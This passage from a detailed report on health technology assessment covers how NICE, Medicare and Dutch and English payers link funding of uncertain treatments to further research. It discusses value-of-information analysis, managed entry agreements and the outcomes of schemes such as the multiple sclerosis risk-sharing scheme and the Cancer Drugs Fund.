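| Loss from withholding clopidogrel until the results arrive | −1,515 | −4,875 |
| Only in research compared with approval | +1,293 | −4,700 |

With a longer wait, more patients go without the drug and fewer benefit from the results.

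The trial might also fail to recruit or never report. For each possible delay, Claxton and colleagues estimated how likely a trial must be to report before restriction is worthwhile. Approval is better if the trial is certain to report but takes four years, or if it takes one year but has only a 50% chance of reporting. They concluded that approval was probably right, because a suitable trial was unlikely to be both fast enough and likely enough to report. Their estimates also favour research somewhat, since even a good trial leaves some doubt and doctors do not always follow the results.

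The finding about the one-year trial seems to depend on what the NHS does if the trial fails. It fits the published totals only if clopidogrel then stays restricted for the full ten years, which loses about 8,500 QALYs compared with approval, whereas one year of restriction loses about 760. If the NHS promised to approve the drug after a year even without results, a 50% chance of the trial succeeding would probably be enough to justify the restriction. But a company that expected approval after a failed trial would have less reason to make the trial succeed.

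### Counterpulsation and the nine-year limit

Counterpulsation, the angina treatment, was only just cost-effective, and equipment accounted for 19% of its total cost. Analysts usually spread the price of a machine over all the patients it is likely to treat, which leaves out the risk that the treatment will be withdrawn early. For example, a £100,000 machine that treats ten patients a year for ten years adds £1,000 to the cost of each treatment. If the NHS withdraws the treatment after three years, the machine will have treated only 30 patients, at £3,333 each.

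The treatment itself is also a risky investment, because the NHS pays for it at the start and the health gains build up slowly. On average, a patient's gains take 14 years to make up for the health the money would have produced elsewhere. For the whole population treated over ten years, breaking even takes 17 years.

If a trial later shows that counterpulsation does not work well enough, the NHS can't recover what it has already spent. Unlike clopidogrel patients, people with stable angina can usually wait for the results before starting treatment, so the NHS can avoid that risk.

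The table compares the options with rejection at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, before subtracting the cost of the trial:

| Recommendation | Gain if results arrive after three years (QALYs) | Gain if results arrive after seven years (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval without research | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approval with research | 3,982 | 2,434 |
| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |

Use only in research is better than approval with research as long as the results arrive within nine years, even if the trial could go ahead after approval. It probably couldn't, because the trial would have to be randomised to measure the first-year improvement in quality of life. The alternative would then be approval without research, which is even worse.

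The trial does not need to be as likely to produce results as one for clopidogrel. Claxton and colleagues found that restricting counterpulsation could be right even if the chance of getting results was fairly low. The expected gain from approval is so small that little is lost by withholding it.

The recommendation might well be different at a higher threshold. At £30,000 per QALY, the expected gain from approval is more than ten times as large, so a delay would forgo far more benefit. The recommendation also depends on counting early treatment spending as an irrecoverable cost. Claxton and colleagues acknowledge that few people recognise such costs, and call for more research on how much they matter for other treatments.

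### How price changes the recommendation

A lower price raises a treatment's net benefit, so it can change the recommendation without any new evidence. In the trial example, suppose again that the trial has 200 patients per arm, takes four years and cannot go ahead after approval. The best recommendation depends on the average net benefit at the company's price:

| Average net benefit per patient | Best recommendation |
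|---|---|
| Below about −£430 | Rejection |
| About −£430 to £130 | Only in research |
| Above about £130 | Approval |

A payer that could only approve or reject a treatment would approve it at any price below break-even. If the payer can also restrict the treatment to research, the company has to charge £130 per patient less than the break-even price to win approval. But the company can charge up to £430 more than the break-even price and still have the NHS use the treatment in a study.

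Claxton and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. Once a payer accounts for uncertainty and irrecoverable costs, the highest price at which it should approve a treatment is never above the price at which the treatment just becomes cost-effective, and is often below it. Patented drugs are often priced close to that point. Drugs priced this way take longest to break even, which makes their irrecoverable costs larger.

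If a treatment might do more harm than good, the NHS may be right to reject it or restrict it to research even if the company offers it free.

### A reason to bring evidence earlier

A company facing this policy can keep its price high and sell only to patients in research, cut the price to win approval, or run the necessary trial before launch. Running the trial before launch becomes more attractive if companies can predict what NICE will do. They would have most reason to collect early the evidence that nobody can collect after approval, such as a randomised comparison with existing care.

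Resolving all the uncertainty about clopidogrel before its appraisal would have been worth £54 million more to the NHS than the best available policy if research would otherwise take two years, and £80 million more if it would take seven. For counterpulsation, the gain would have been £62 million if research would otherwise take three years, and £134 million if it would take seven.

If a publicly funded trial shows that a drug works better than expected, the company may be able to raise its price and keep the benefit. The NHS benefits mainly when the results are disappointing, because it can then pay less or stop using the drug. Claxton and colleagues therefore suggest that companies might contribute to the cost of public trials that could help their products.

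All this assumes that companies take the policy seriously. By 2010 NICE was making fewer recommendations of this kind, so a company planning a trial had little reason to expect one.

### Who bears the loss?

When NICE restricts a promising treatment to research, today's patients lose an expected benefit so that later patients can have better care. Claxton and colleagues, who worked with two ethics advisers, argue that NICE already makes such trade-offs. It often rejects treatments when the evidence is favourable but weak, which benefits future patients. NICE also gives no weight to whether the patients who will benefit from a decision can be identified.

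This shows that the policy is consistent with what NICE already does, but it doesn't justify what NICE does. The sacrifice is also easier to defend for some diseases than for others. Many people with stable angina would live to benefit from a counterpulsation trial, while a patient who needs clopidogrel now gains almost nothing from results in three years.

Another concern is that early access has a more certain benefit than research that may never finish. The boundary for clopidogrel partly accounts for this by including the chance that the trial does not report. The comparison also assumes that NICE picks the better treatment more often than chance would. Claxton and colleagues found little evidence on whether it does, and recommended checking NICE's early judgments against later research.

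### Would an ethics committee allow the trial?

Research ethics committees normally approve a randomised trial only if there is real doubt about which treatment is more effective, a condition called equipoise. NICE may want a trial when everyone agrees that the new treatment works better and the only doubt is whether it works well enough to justify its price. Patients in the comparison group would then receive the treatment known to be less effective.

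Claxton and colleagues argue that doubt about the size of the benefit should be enough to restrict a treatment to use in research. If NICE would otherwise reject the treatment, a trial gives some patients access to it and leaves nobody worse off. If NICE would otherwise approve it, patients outside the trial lose access. But approval may harm other NHS patients by diverting money from their care, and without a trial nobody will find out whether it does.

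The reply is convincing when the alternative is rejection. It is weaker for clopidogrel and counterpulsation, which looked cost-effective, because an ethics committee could reasonably ask why NICE doesn't just approve them. NICE would have to explain its reasoning and get the committee's agreement before relying on such a trial.

Patients might also feel forced to join a trial if they can't get the treatment any other way. Claxton and colleagues regard this as an offer rather than a threat, as long as people who refuse still receive normal NHS care. Researchers must also make clear that joining does not guarantee the new treatment. Access may also depend on whether someone lives near a participating hospital. Claxton and colleagues accept that this is unfair, but think valuable research can justify it if the organisers keep the unfairness to a minimum.

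### What if the promised research never happens?

Approval with research avoids most of these objections because every patient can have the treatment. But once a company has full access to the market, it has less reason to finish a study that might damage its sales. NICE could threaten to withdraw the treatment if the company does not finish the study.

Suppose NICE approves a drug on condition that a study is done, and three years later nobody has done it. The evidence hasn't changed, so it seems the decision shouldn't either. If NICE withdraws the drug, new patients lose a treatment that earlier patients received on the same evidence, though the missing study isn't their fault. In the 2011 version of their work, Claxton and colleagues concluded that the threat to withdraw the drug was neither ethical nor credible.

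The evidence may not be quite the same, because a company that could have run the study and chose not to may have expected a bad result. But studies also fail for lack of funding or volunteers, so that inference is weak.

Claxton and colleagues preferred contracts with penalties that the NHS could enforce against the company, so that patients would not suffer if it failed to do the research. They also suggested that public bodies could run the research and recover the cost from the company, either directly or through a lower price. NICE had no such mechanism at the time, so a committee that chose approval with research had to allow for a real chance that the research would never happen.

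## How NICE has used research-linked recommendations

NICE has linked some of its recommendations to research since its first year of appraisals. Claxton and colleagues reviewed all 184 appraisals up to January 2010, before their checklist existed. In 40 of them, the draft or final guidance restricted a treatment to research or approved it with a call for more evidence. NICE dropped that recommendation from 11 of the 40 before the final version. Of the remaining 29, which were 16% of all appraisals, 25 restricted the treatment to research and four approved it with a call for more evidence.

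NICE made these recommendations in 47% of its appraisals of surgical and other procedures, 27% of those on devices and 11% of those on drugs. More than half applied only to particular groups of patients.

Some of NICE's research-linked recommendations were precise about what data to collect. When NICE approved two drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, it told doctors to enter consenting patients in a national register and report on doses, results and side effects every six months. Its recommendation for one group of people with ulcerative colitis was vaguer, saying only that doctors should use the drug infliximab in clinical trials. Claxton and colleagues suggest that such a recommendation may be a weak form of rejection, sometimes called a "polite no".

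### What committees asked for, and what they left out

In 19 of the 29 cases, the committee wanted better evidence of how well the treatment worked compared with the alternatives. It asked for longer-term data in seven cases and mentioned uncertainty about cost-effectiveness in six, but always together with a clinical question. It called for an experimental study, such as a randomised trial, in 14 cases and an observational study in seven. In the other eight, it either wanted both or was unclear about the type of study.

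None of the guidance documents discussed irrecoverable costs or compared the benefits of research with its cost. Few addressed whether anyone was likely to do the research. The published summaries are short, so committees may have discussed more than they recorded. Irrecoverable costs probably did arise. In three appraisals, the NHS got longer than the usual three months to start funding the treatment, apparently in part because staff needed training.

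Committees mostly restricted treatments to research when they would otherwise have rejected them. Of the 25 recommendations for use only in research, 23 were for treatments that the committee did not consider cost-effective. The two exceptions were liquid-based cytology and computerised cognitive behavioural therapy.

Liquid-based cytology is a way of preparing cervical screening samples in liquid instead of smearing the cells directly onto a slide. Its estimated cost of £1,100 or £2,500 per life-year gained, depending on the interval between screenings, looked like very good value. But laboratories would have had to change their equipment and retrain their staff. In 2000 NICE asked for pilot projects to measure the effects on test results, laboratory productivity and primary care. It recommended the method for routine use in 2003, after further evidence that included a Scottish study of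 the method in use. Delay may well have been right, because the NHS could not easily have undone a national changeover, though NICE did not give that as its reason.

Computerised cognitive behavioural therapy delivers a talking therapy through a computer program. NICE first restricted all such programs to research and asked, among other things, how much training staff would need to support patients. When new trials and other studies became available, it recommended some programs for routine use and kept others restricted to research.

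### What happened when NICE looked again

By 2010 NICE had reviewed ten of the 29 cases:

| Evidence at the review | What NICE did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | Recommended routine use | 3 |
| New evidence | Recommended some products and restricted others | 1 |
| New evidence | Kept the restriction | 2 |
| New evidence | Left the use out of the guideline that replaced the appraisal | 1 |
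| No new evidence of effectiveness | Kept or tightened the restriction | 2 |
| No new evidence of effectiveness | Recommended routine use | 1 |

Claxton and colleagues say that new evidence led to routine use in four cases, but their list shows that in one of these the new guideline did not cover the use in question. In the last case in the table, NICE lifted the restriction because doctors had begun using the drug earlier in the disease. Demand for the later use had fallen, and further data would have been hard to collect.

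New evidence in seven cases out of ten is a fairly good result, but it may overstate the policy's effect. Researchers might have done some of these studies anyway, and NICE could postpone a review if there was nothing new to consider. NICE had also considered reviewing another 16 appraisals but had not completed those reviews. Six were waiting for study results, and six were under way or scheduled. NICE had cancelled two for lack of evidence and two because the technology was obsolete.

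### Why these recommendations became rare

From 2000 to 2006, 26 of 112 pieces of final guidance (23%) included a research-linked recommendation. From 2007 to 2009, only 3 of 72 did (4%).

The fall coincided with the introduction of the single technology appraisal, which NICE began using in 2006 to assess new drugs faster. By January 2010, just one such appraisal had ended in a recommendation for use only in research, and none in approval with research. This is surprising, because new drugs usually have less evidence than older ones.

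Claxton and colleagues offer several explanations for why research-linked recommendations became rarer. The new, faster process gave committees less time, and it may have shifted the burden of proof onto companies, so that committees saw less need to ask the NHS for research. People who attended the project's workshops thought that NICE had become more careful about how it worded guidance. NICE may also have learned how hard it was to get funders to pay for the studies it wanted. The faster process cannot be the whole explanation, because these recommendations also became rarer in the older process for appraising several treatments together.

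Companies were also increasingly able to offer a discount instead of more evidence, though a discount does not show how well a drug works. In its draft guidance on bortezomib, a cancer drug, NICE recommended use only in research. It then rejected the drug outright, because no further studies were planned and new ones would have been difficult. NICE approved bortezomib after the company offered a scheme that reduced its cost.

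NICE's statistics cannot be used to update the 2010 count directly. *An Analysis of NICE Technology Appraisal Decisions* (O'Neill, Cole and colleagues, 2016) describes NICE's four categories: recommended, optimised (recommended for fewer patients than the licence allows), only in research, and not recommended. There is no category for approval with research, and NICE had put the four early examples under three different headings. NICE also counts decisions on individual treatments, and one appraisal can contain several. There were 407 such decisions between January 2007 and June 2016. More recently, NICE reported that it recommended 91% of medicines. This leaves at most 9% for rejection and use only in research combined, so restriction to research must be uncommon for new medicines.

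### The rules in 2026

In its manual of 31 March 2026, NICE still tells committees to be more cautious when the evidence is less certain, and to want more certainty when a treatment would have a large effect on NHS resources. Committees can accept more uncertainty for rare diseases, for treatments used mainly in children, and for innovative and complex technologies.

Companies and assessment groups must report the probability that the decision would be different if the true cost-effectiveness were known. They must also identify uncertainties that more evidence is unlikely to reduce. Committees then have to consider how likely a wrong decision is and what its consequences would be for patients and the NHS. The EVPI combines the probability of a wrong decision with its consequences, but NICE asks for a number only for the probability.

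If a medicine might be cost-effective but the evidence is too uncertain, the committee can recommend managed access, which pays for the medicine for up to five years while evidence is collected. It can also restrict the medicine to research, in which case the NHS has no duty to fund it. Since 2025, the standard wording has been that "more research is needed" before the NHS can fund the treatment.

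Before restricting a treatment to research, a committee must consider most of the research questions in the 2012 checklist and weigh early access against better evidence. The manual does not mention irrecoverable costs in this context. The committee can make these judgments without a formal value-of-information result such as an EVPI.

### Early value assessment

Research-linked recommendations have become common again for devices and digital tools. In 2022 NICE launched early value assessment, now called early-use assessment, for promising products with little evidence so far. An assessment usually takes about six months, including nine weeks for the external assessment group.

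Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee can recommend that the NHS use a product while further evidence is generated, ask for more research before routine use, or advise against use. For the first option, the product must plausibly meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and the NHS must be able to manage the risks. NHS organisations can then pay for it from their core budgets but do not have to.

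These rules deal with irrecoverable costs more directly than the rules for medicines. If the NHS could not recover large costs after a change of recommendation, the committee should require more confidence that the product is good value. This is difficult to put into practice. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), who work for one of the groups that carry out these assessments, point out in *NICE's early value assessment* that NICE has no guidance on estimating the costs of training staff and connecting a product to existing computer systems. Removing the product later may cost more still.

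Each conditional recommendation comes with a plan listing the evidence that NICE will need, normally within three years. The company must organise the studies and find the money for them. NICE checks after six months that work has begun, asks about progress after a year, and then expects annual reports. It can withdraw the recommendation if the company does not take part or if the evidence will not be enough to answer the essential questions.

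A conditional recommendation can look like either approval or refusal. In December 2026, NICE published draft guidance on five AI tools that help radiologists look for prostate cancer on MRI scans. National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* presented this as an endorsement, while Yesil's *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout* (2026) presented it as a delay. According to Yesil, the NHS could use the tools for two years while evidence is collected, but only as a second reader alongside a radiologist.

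### How much analysis lies behind these recommendations

*Methods used in early value assessments for NICE* (Johnson, Orozco-Leal and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 assessment reports published by July 2024. Only two used value-of-information analysis. Six had too little data for a full economic evaluation, and only six included the probabilistic analysis that an EVPI calculation needs.

NICE does not require value-of-information analysis here either. Lovell and colleagues think it could help show whether collecting the evidence is worth the cost, including the cost of reversing the decision. But they say assessment groups often lack the time and expertise. They also warn that these quick models are unreliable in borderline cases, which are common and tend to have the highest EVPI.

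Early use also shifts financial risk from the company to the NHS. A product that poses little risk to each patient can still be an expensive mistake if many people use it.

### Has the promised evidence arrived?

By 2 May 2025 NICE had published 21 early value assessments, and 19 had led to recommendations for evidence generation. Of the 17 with published plans, 11 were expected to produce results within three years, three within two years and one within four, while two had no date. When Lovell and colleagues published their commentary in October 2025, none had finished collecting evidence. They expected the first reassessments in 2026.

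*Strength of Evidence to Support Decision-Making on the Use of Digital Mental* (Hopkin, Coole and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team mostly from NICE, reviewed nine evaluations covering 30 digital mental health products. Of the 42 recommendations, two were for routine use, 20 were for use while evidence was generated and 20 were for use only in research. Five products had no relevant studies. Only eight had at least one study that met all the team's criteria for quality and relevance, which included randomisation, reporting of side effects and results from the UK.

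Seven of the nine evaluations had evidence plans. In six of these plans, the essential evidence still needed included what the product cost to deliver and its effect on the use of other services. In five, it included how well the product worked compared with the alternatives. NICE had withdrawn its recommendations on two products, but only because they were no longer available in England.

Funding may be one obstacle. Public funders gave £7.8 million to seven projects in one round and had not confirmed a second by October 2025. Lovell and colleagues also worry that companies will fail to deliver the agreed data, as has often happened with drugs. The plans set no quality standards, and a company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty except a greater risk of rejection later.

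Jarrom (2025), of Wales's assessment body, says in *Early health technology assessment* that NICE will need to think carefully about withdrawing a product if the evidence is disappointing or never comes. The threat of withdrawal is probably more credible than it is for a drug, because many of these products supplement a service that patients could still use without them. It will become less credible as more clinics train staff and reorganise work around a product. Jarrom suggests tracking how many early recommendations change after the evidence period, and knows of no research showing whether early assessment of devices leads to better decisions later.

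## Paying for a treatment while evidence is collected

A payer that finds a treatment promising but poorly tested can also bargain with the company. Health economists call the resulting contracts managed entry agreements. Some lower the price, some require more data, and some do both:

| Agreement | How it works | What the payer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Discount | The company lowers the price for every patient | Nothing new |
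| Cap | The company pays for treatment beyond a set number of cycles | How long patients stay on treatment |
| Payment by results | The company refunds the cost for patients who do not respond | How many respond, but not how many would have improved anyway |
| Coverage with evidence development | The payer funds the treatment on condition that a study or registry collects data on it | Anything from very little to a firm answer, depending on the study |

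Simple financial agreements are the most common kind, according to *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025). Staff of the Dutch HTA body co-wrote this review of Dutch practice.

Payment by results mostly shares financial risk and produces little evidence of how a drug compares with the old treatment. Suppose a drug costs £10,000 per patient and the company refunds the cost for patients who do not improve. If 100 patients take it and 40 improve, rather than the 60 the company expected, the payer spends £400,000 instead of £600,000. But if 30 of those 40 would have improved on the old treatment, the drug has helped ten people at £40,000 each. The payer cannot learn this from the refunds, because every patient took the drug.

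### What a price cut can settle

*The HTA Risk Analysis Chart* (Grimm, Strong and colleagues, 2017) proposed a bar chart to help committees see which kind of agreement they need. Each treatment option has one bar with two parts. The first part is the EVPI, which is the same for every option because it measures the uncertainty in the whole decision. The second is the average net benefit lost by choosing that option instead of the one that looks best on present evidence, so it is zero for the best option. When a new drug is too expensive, this second part is the loss from paying too much for it.

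A price cut reduces the overpayment but adds no evidence. The table shows the effect in the earlier trial example, where the average net benefit has a standard deviation of £1,000. It now starts from a price at which the drug loses £1,500 per patient on average:

| Price cut per patient | Average net benefit | Cost of paying too much | EVPI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −£1,500 | £1,500 | £29 | £1,529 |
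| £1,200 | −£300 | £300 | £267 | £567 |
| £1,500 | £0 | £0 | £399 | £399 |
| £3,500 | +£2,000 | £0 | £8 | £8 |

A price cut of £1,500 ends the overpayment but only brings the drug to break-even, where the EVPI is highest. The price would have to fall much further for approval to be a safe decision.

Grimm and colleagues found both patterns in past NICE appraisals. At its list price, trabectedin, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, cost £52,000 per QALY, against the £50,000 threshold used for treatments at the end of life. The loss per patient was £1,000 from overpayment and £1,457 from uncertainty. The company then agreed to pay for any treatment beyond the fifth cycle, which lowered the cost to £35,000 per QALY, far enough below the threshold to remove both losses.

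Lenalidomide, a drug for a group of bone marrow disorders, was much further from being affordable. It cost £70,000 per QALY, against a threshold of £20,000. A cap of 26 cycles reduced the cost to £25,000 per QALY and cut the overpayment from almost £35,000 per patient to £4,700. The EVPI rose from zero to £1,100, because it was no longer obvious that the drug was too expensive.

The third example is less convincing. Grimm and colleagues credit a discount on nilotinib, a leukaemia drug, with removing a loss of £17,200 per patient, but most of the improvement came from using a higher threshold. They measured the loss before the discount at a threshold of £20,000 and the loss after it at £30,000, and they say the discount had only a small effect on the cost per QALY.

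A study reduces the EVPI by its EVSI, but the payer keeps overpaying while it waits for the results. Suppose the payer in the table gets the £1,200 discount, funds the drug for everyone and runs the four-year trial with 200 patients per arm. The trial is worth about £1.5 million and costs £1.1 million. Meanwhile, the payer loses about £2.2 million because the price is still £300 too high. It would do better to pay only for patients in the trial, or to insist on another £300 off until the results arrive.

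### Designing an agreement that answers something

The data should answer a question that could change the payer's decision. In *Coverage With Evidence Development*, Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022) reviewed the 27 programmes of this kind run by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people. They found that four, all from 2005 and 2006, listed no specific question.

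Finding a comparison group is harder. Routine funding often rules out a randomised trial, so many agreements rely on a registry of treated patients. A registry can show how often an artificial heart valve fails within five years, but to show how much longer patients live because of the valve, researchers also need data on similar people who didn't get one.

The agreement must also run long enough for the outcome to appear, but not so long that better treatments arrive before it ends. Somebody also has to pay for the data. In the current Dutch programme, the company pays and an independent institute carries out the analysis. Medicare has no general rule about who pays, so a programme can end up with no study at all. In 2011 it offered to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches within approved studies. Nobody stood to make much profit from oxygen and no researchers came forward, so Medicare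 gave up after ten years.

Finally, the payer and the company need to agree in advance what happens if the results are poor.

### Medicare and the lung surgery trial

Medicare pays for care that is "reasonable and necessary", and cost is not formally part of that test. Its programmes therefore address whether treatments work in older patients, rather than whether they are worth the price.

The best-known success, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial, came before the formal programme. In the 1990s surgeons began removing damaged lung tissue from people with severe emphysema so that the rest of the lung could work better. In 1996 Medicare stopped paying for the operation outside research. It then helped to fund the trial by covering patients' care, while the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute paid most of the research costs. The trial randomly assigned 1,218 patients to surgery with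 medical care or to medical care alone.

In 2001 the investigators stopped enrolling patients with the worst lung function and certain patterns of damage, because 16% of such patients who had surgery died within 30 days, compared with none of those who did not. The main results, published in 2003, showed no overall difference in survival, but patients whose damage was mainly in the upper lobes and who could exercise very little had about half the risk of death if they had surgery. Medicare then agreed to pay for surgery in the groups that seemed to benefit and excluded the high-risk patients.

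The trial worked because Medicare paid for the operation only within it, which gave patients a reason to join and provided a proper comparison group. Medicare also had no established service to shut down when the results came in.

### What the later programmes produced

Few of the programmes since 2005 have ended so clearly. By 2022 Medicare had closed six of the 27 (22%), none of them with a national refusal to pay. In four it dropped the data requirement and kept national coverage, after 4 to 12 years. In the other two, home oxygen and artificial hearts, it withdrew the national policy after 10 and 13 years and left the decision to regional contractors.

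More studies have reported results than this suggests. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) traced 116 approved studies of 26 treatments and tests. By July 2023, 57 had reported some results, although only 32 were complete. The studies had produced 556 papers, and clinical guidelines cited more than a quarter of the papers from trials and over 40% of those from registries. Doctors evidently found the work useful, but researchers might have done some of these studies even if Medicare hadn't required them.

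The programmes last so long partly because Medicare did not say at the start what result would end them. A registry of implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms, ran for more than 12 years. Taking part was a heavy burden for hospitals, so they had good reason to leave once Medicare stopped requiring it in 2018.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, issued guidance in 2024 called *Coverage with Evidence Development*. It asks for a schedule of milestones, a threshold for success agreed in advance and results within 12 months of a study's main completion date. CMS accepts observational studies if they can credibly answer the question, and acknowledges that some questions need a randomised trial. It also says that coverage under these programmes should be time-limited and that it plans to re-examine the evidence when an approved study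 finishes. But it sets no maximum number of years, and the guidance does not bind the agency.

Medicare still uses the policy for heart devices. In June 2026 it proposed paying to replace the aortic valve through a catheter in people whose valve is severely narrowed but who have no symptoms, if they join an approved study (Kelly, 2026, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved one catheter-delivered valve for these patients in 2025.

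### The Alzheimer's registry

The policy became much more controversial when Medicare applied it to antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes rule on limited payment for Alzheimer's drugs* reported that in 2022 Medicare limited coverage of these antibodies to patients in qualifying studies. The only one on the market then was aducanumab.

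That December the Alzheimer's Association asked Medicare to drop the study requirement in its *Final and Formal Request for Reconsideration of National Coverage Determination* (2022). CMS (2023) refused in February because it did not yet have evidence that met its criteria for reopening the decision. In June it announced a looser condition for antibodies with full FDA approval. Medicare would pay if the patient's doctor took part in a registry and had a suitable clinical team, according to the American Hospital Association's *CMS announces new details on plan to cover new Alzheimer's drugs* (2023).

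This made it much easier for patients to get the drugs, but a registry with no comparison group is a poor way to find out how much they help. It is better suited to counting side effects such as bleeding in the brain. Citeline's *Leqembi Coverage Expansion* reported that Biogen and Eisai still hoped to have the registry requirement removed, although the head of Medicare had promised Congress that it would not be too burdensome.

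### Multiple sclerosis drugs in the UK

The UK tried to link price to results across a whole group of patients. In 2002 NICE declined to recommend beta interferons and glatiramer acetate for multiple sclerosis because they cost too much for their likely benefit. The Department of Health then agreed with four companies that the NHS would provide the drugs while researchers followed more than 5,000 patients for ten years.

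The agreement set prices at which the drugs were expected to cost no more than £36,000 per QALY over 20 years. Every two years, analysts were to compare patients' disability with a forecast. If patients did worse than forecast by more than an agreed margin, the companies would have to lower their prices to bring the expected cost back to £36,000 per QALY.

The scheme had no randomised control group, and its forecast relied on older records of untreated patients in Ontario, Canada. The first results, which covered two years of treatment, did not appear until 2009. Treated patients had deteriorated faster than forecast, and even faster than the model predicted for people without treatment. The scheme's scientific advisers thought it was too early to change prices.

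The health economist James Raftery called the scheme "a costly failure" in the *BMJ* in 2010. He and other critics objected to the delay, the decision not to act on the price rule, and the companies' part in running the scheme. The advisers reasonably argued that two years was too short for such a slow disease. But the agreement had promised a review every two years, and companies could always argue for waiting longer.

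Part of the trouble was that an adjustment to the Ontario records had removed temporary improvements in disability, which made treated patients look worse by comparison. Analysts later switched to comparing them with untreated patients in British Columbia. In the ten-year results, which Jacqueline Palace and colleagues published in 2019, disability worsened more slowly in treated patients than in the comparison group, and treated patients needed a walking aid about four years later. The effect seemed to weaken over time.

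The later comparison was probably better, but it was still not randomised, and the analysts adopted it after the first one had produced unfavourable results for the drugs. A randomised trial would have been far more persuasive, but the NHS had already agreed to supply the drugs to everyone eligible.

### Two Dutch schemes

Between 2006 and 2012 the Netherlands paid for expensive hospital drugs on condition that researchers gathered data on their use and cost-effectiveness for four years. Versteeg and colleagues cite a review of the 12 drugs that reached the four-year point. Eleven needed an extension because the data were late, and the research did not provide enough evidence for a decision at the reassessment.

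Ending payment was even harder. In 2012 a leaked draft showed that the government's advisers were considering whether to stop funding drugs for Pompe and Fabry diseases, two rare inherited disorders. After a public outcry, the government negotiated lower prices and continued to pay.

In 2019 the Netherlands began a new programme for drugs that treat rare diseases or that European regulators have licensed on limited data. The Dutch HTA body first checks whether the proposed research is likely to settle the question within seven years, or 14 in special cases. The company, doctors, patients' organisation and researchers then sign an agreement that includes a plan for ending payment. Health insurance covers the drug only for patients who contribute data.

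The government expected two drugs a year, but by April 2025 only six had entered or were preparing to:

| Drug | Condition | Position in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Larotrectinib and entrectinib | Cancers with a particular genetic change | Routine funding after 22 months, mostly on international data |
| Ataluren | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | Ended after the drug lost its European licence |
| Parathyroid hormone | Underactive parathyroid glands | Ended after the company stopped making it |
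| Teduglutide | Short bowel syndrome | Collecting data |
| Atidarsagene autotemcel | Metachromatic leukodystrophy, an inherited brain disease | Still agreeing terms |

The first two drugs entered through a special route while the HTA body worked out how to assess drugs that treat tumours in any organ. No drug had completed the regular programme and reached a reassessment, so nobody can yet say whether the new design works better.

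The HTA body also invited four other companies to apply, without success. One company said that setting up Dutch data collection was not worth the time and money, and that it would rather wait for the studies European regulators already required. A small country may have too few patients to make a separate study attractive.

Other countries handled the same six drugs differently. Versteeg and colleagues report that France funded two with a compulsory reassessment and rejected two. Any recommendations Canada made involved only financial agreements, while England used both financial and outcome-based agreements. Germany's HTA body has no power to recommend such agreements, so it recommended three drugs without them and rejected two.

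### Why payers rarely withdraw funding

In Medicare's six closed programmes and the current Dutch scheme, no payer has stopped funding a treatment nationally because of its own study. Ataluren came closest, but the European regulator made the decisive judgment. Some treatments may have deserved continued funding. But if every treatment that enters a programme stays funded, the data collection may be only a condition of selling the treatment.

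If a treatment is stopped, the patients already using it and their doctors will object, and the company will lose sales. If the study was weak, they will all have plenty of grounds to dispute its results. The patients who would benefit from spending the money elsewhere seldom know that they would. Costs that can't be recovered make reversing the decision even less attractive.

Versteeg and colleagues cite a Dutch study which found that attempts to end funding were more likely to succeed when doctors, patients and policymakers supported them, when the effect on patients could be softened, and when the people involved had no financial interest in continued funding. Signing an exit plan at the start may help, though a company may be less willing to follow it once it has sales to protect.

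Treating new and existing patients differently may also help. After European regulators first recommended against renewing ataluren's licence in September 2023, the Dutch programme took no new patients but let current ones continue until April 2025, by which time the licence had ended. This limited the number of people who would eventually have to stop, but it meant paying for another year and a half of a drug that probably did too little.

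### Early access and its price

Patient groups and companies object that payers withhold treatments that regulators have already approved. The Alliance for Aging Research's *Facade of Evidence* (2023) describes Medicare's policy as denying coverage to everyone outside a limited study population. Access can also depend on where patients live. *A Roadmap for Improving Medicare’s Application of Coverage with Evidence Development* (Lakdawalla, Tunis and colleagues, 2024) notes that Medicare sometimes pays for a technology only at specialist centres.

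CMS says the programmes generally expand access, because Medicare would otherwise not cover these treatments at all. The critics are comparing the programmes with coverage for every patient, and by that comparison, limiting coverage to study participants reduces access. Their case is stronger when there is no study to join, as with home oxygen, because then no patient can get coverage through the programme.

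Some critics want Medicare to abandon the policy. Tunis, Hatfield and colleagues argue in *Medicare Coverage Of Medical Technologies In A New Era* (2025) that Medicare should instead make the procedures quicker and the studies more flexible, because abolishing the policy would leave it with fewer ways to pay for a treatment whose benefits are still in doubt.

Companies also have to decide whether evidence is worth more to them than an immediate sale. *Stick or Twist?* (Gladwell, Bullement and Cowell, 2020) adapts the EVSI to this choice. A company can "stick" by accepting a low permanent price based on cautious assumptions, or "twist" by collecting more data in the hope of a higher price later. The value of twisting is the company's expected discounted profit after the study minus its profit from sticking. In the paper's invented example, a committee doubts that a cancer drug cures anyone,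 while the company thinks there is a 75% chance that it does.

A company that privately expects bad results has good reason to avoid a serious study, so a company's willingness to run one is mildly encouraging, provided that it would have to accept a lower price or lose its funding if the study went badly. If the payer can't enforce that, even a company with a poor drug gains by agreeing to collect data, because it can sell the drug in the meantime.

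## England's Cancer Drugs Fund before and after 2016

England has run two very different schemes called the Cancer Drugs Fund. From 2010 to 2016, the fund paid for cancer drugs that the NHS did not routinely provide, and hospitals recorded very little about how patients fared. Since July 2016, it has paid for drugs that NICE considers promising but uncertain, while companies and the NHS collect data for a second appraisal.

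### Paying for drugs that NICE had turned down

In July 2010 the government's clinical director for cancer reported that the UK used newly launched cancer drugs at about 45% of the average rate in 13 similar countries. Charities were campaigning for better access, and individual patients' cases regularly made the news. The new coalition government promised people the cancer drugs their doctors thought would help them, and opened an interim fund that October.

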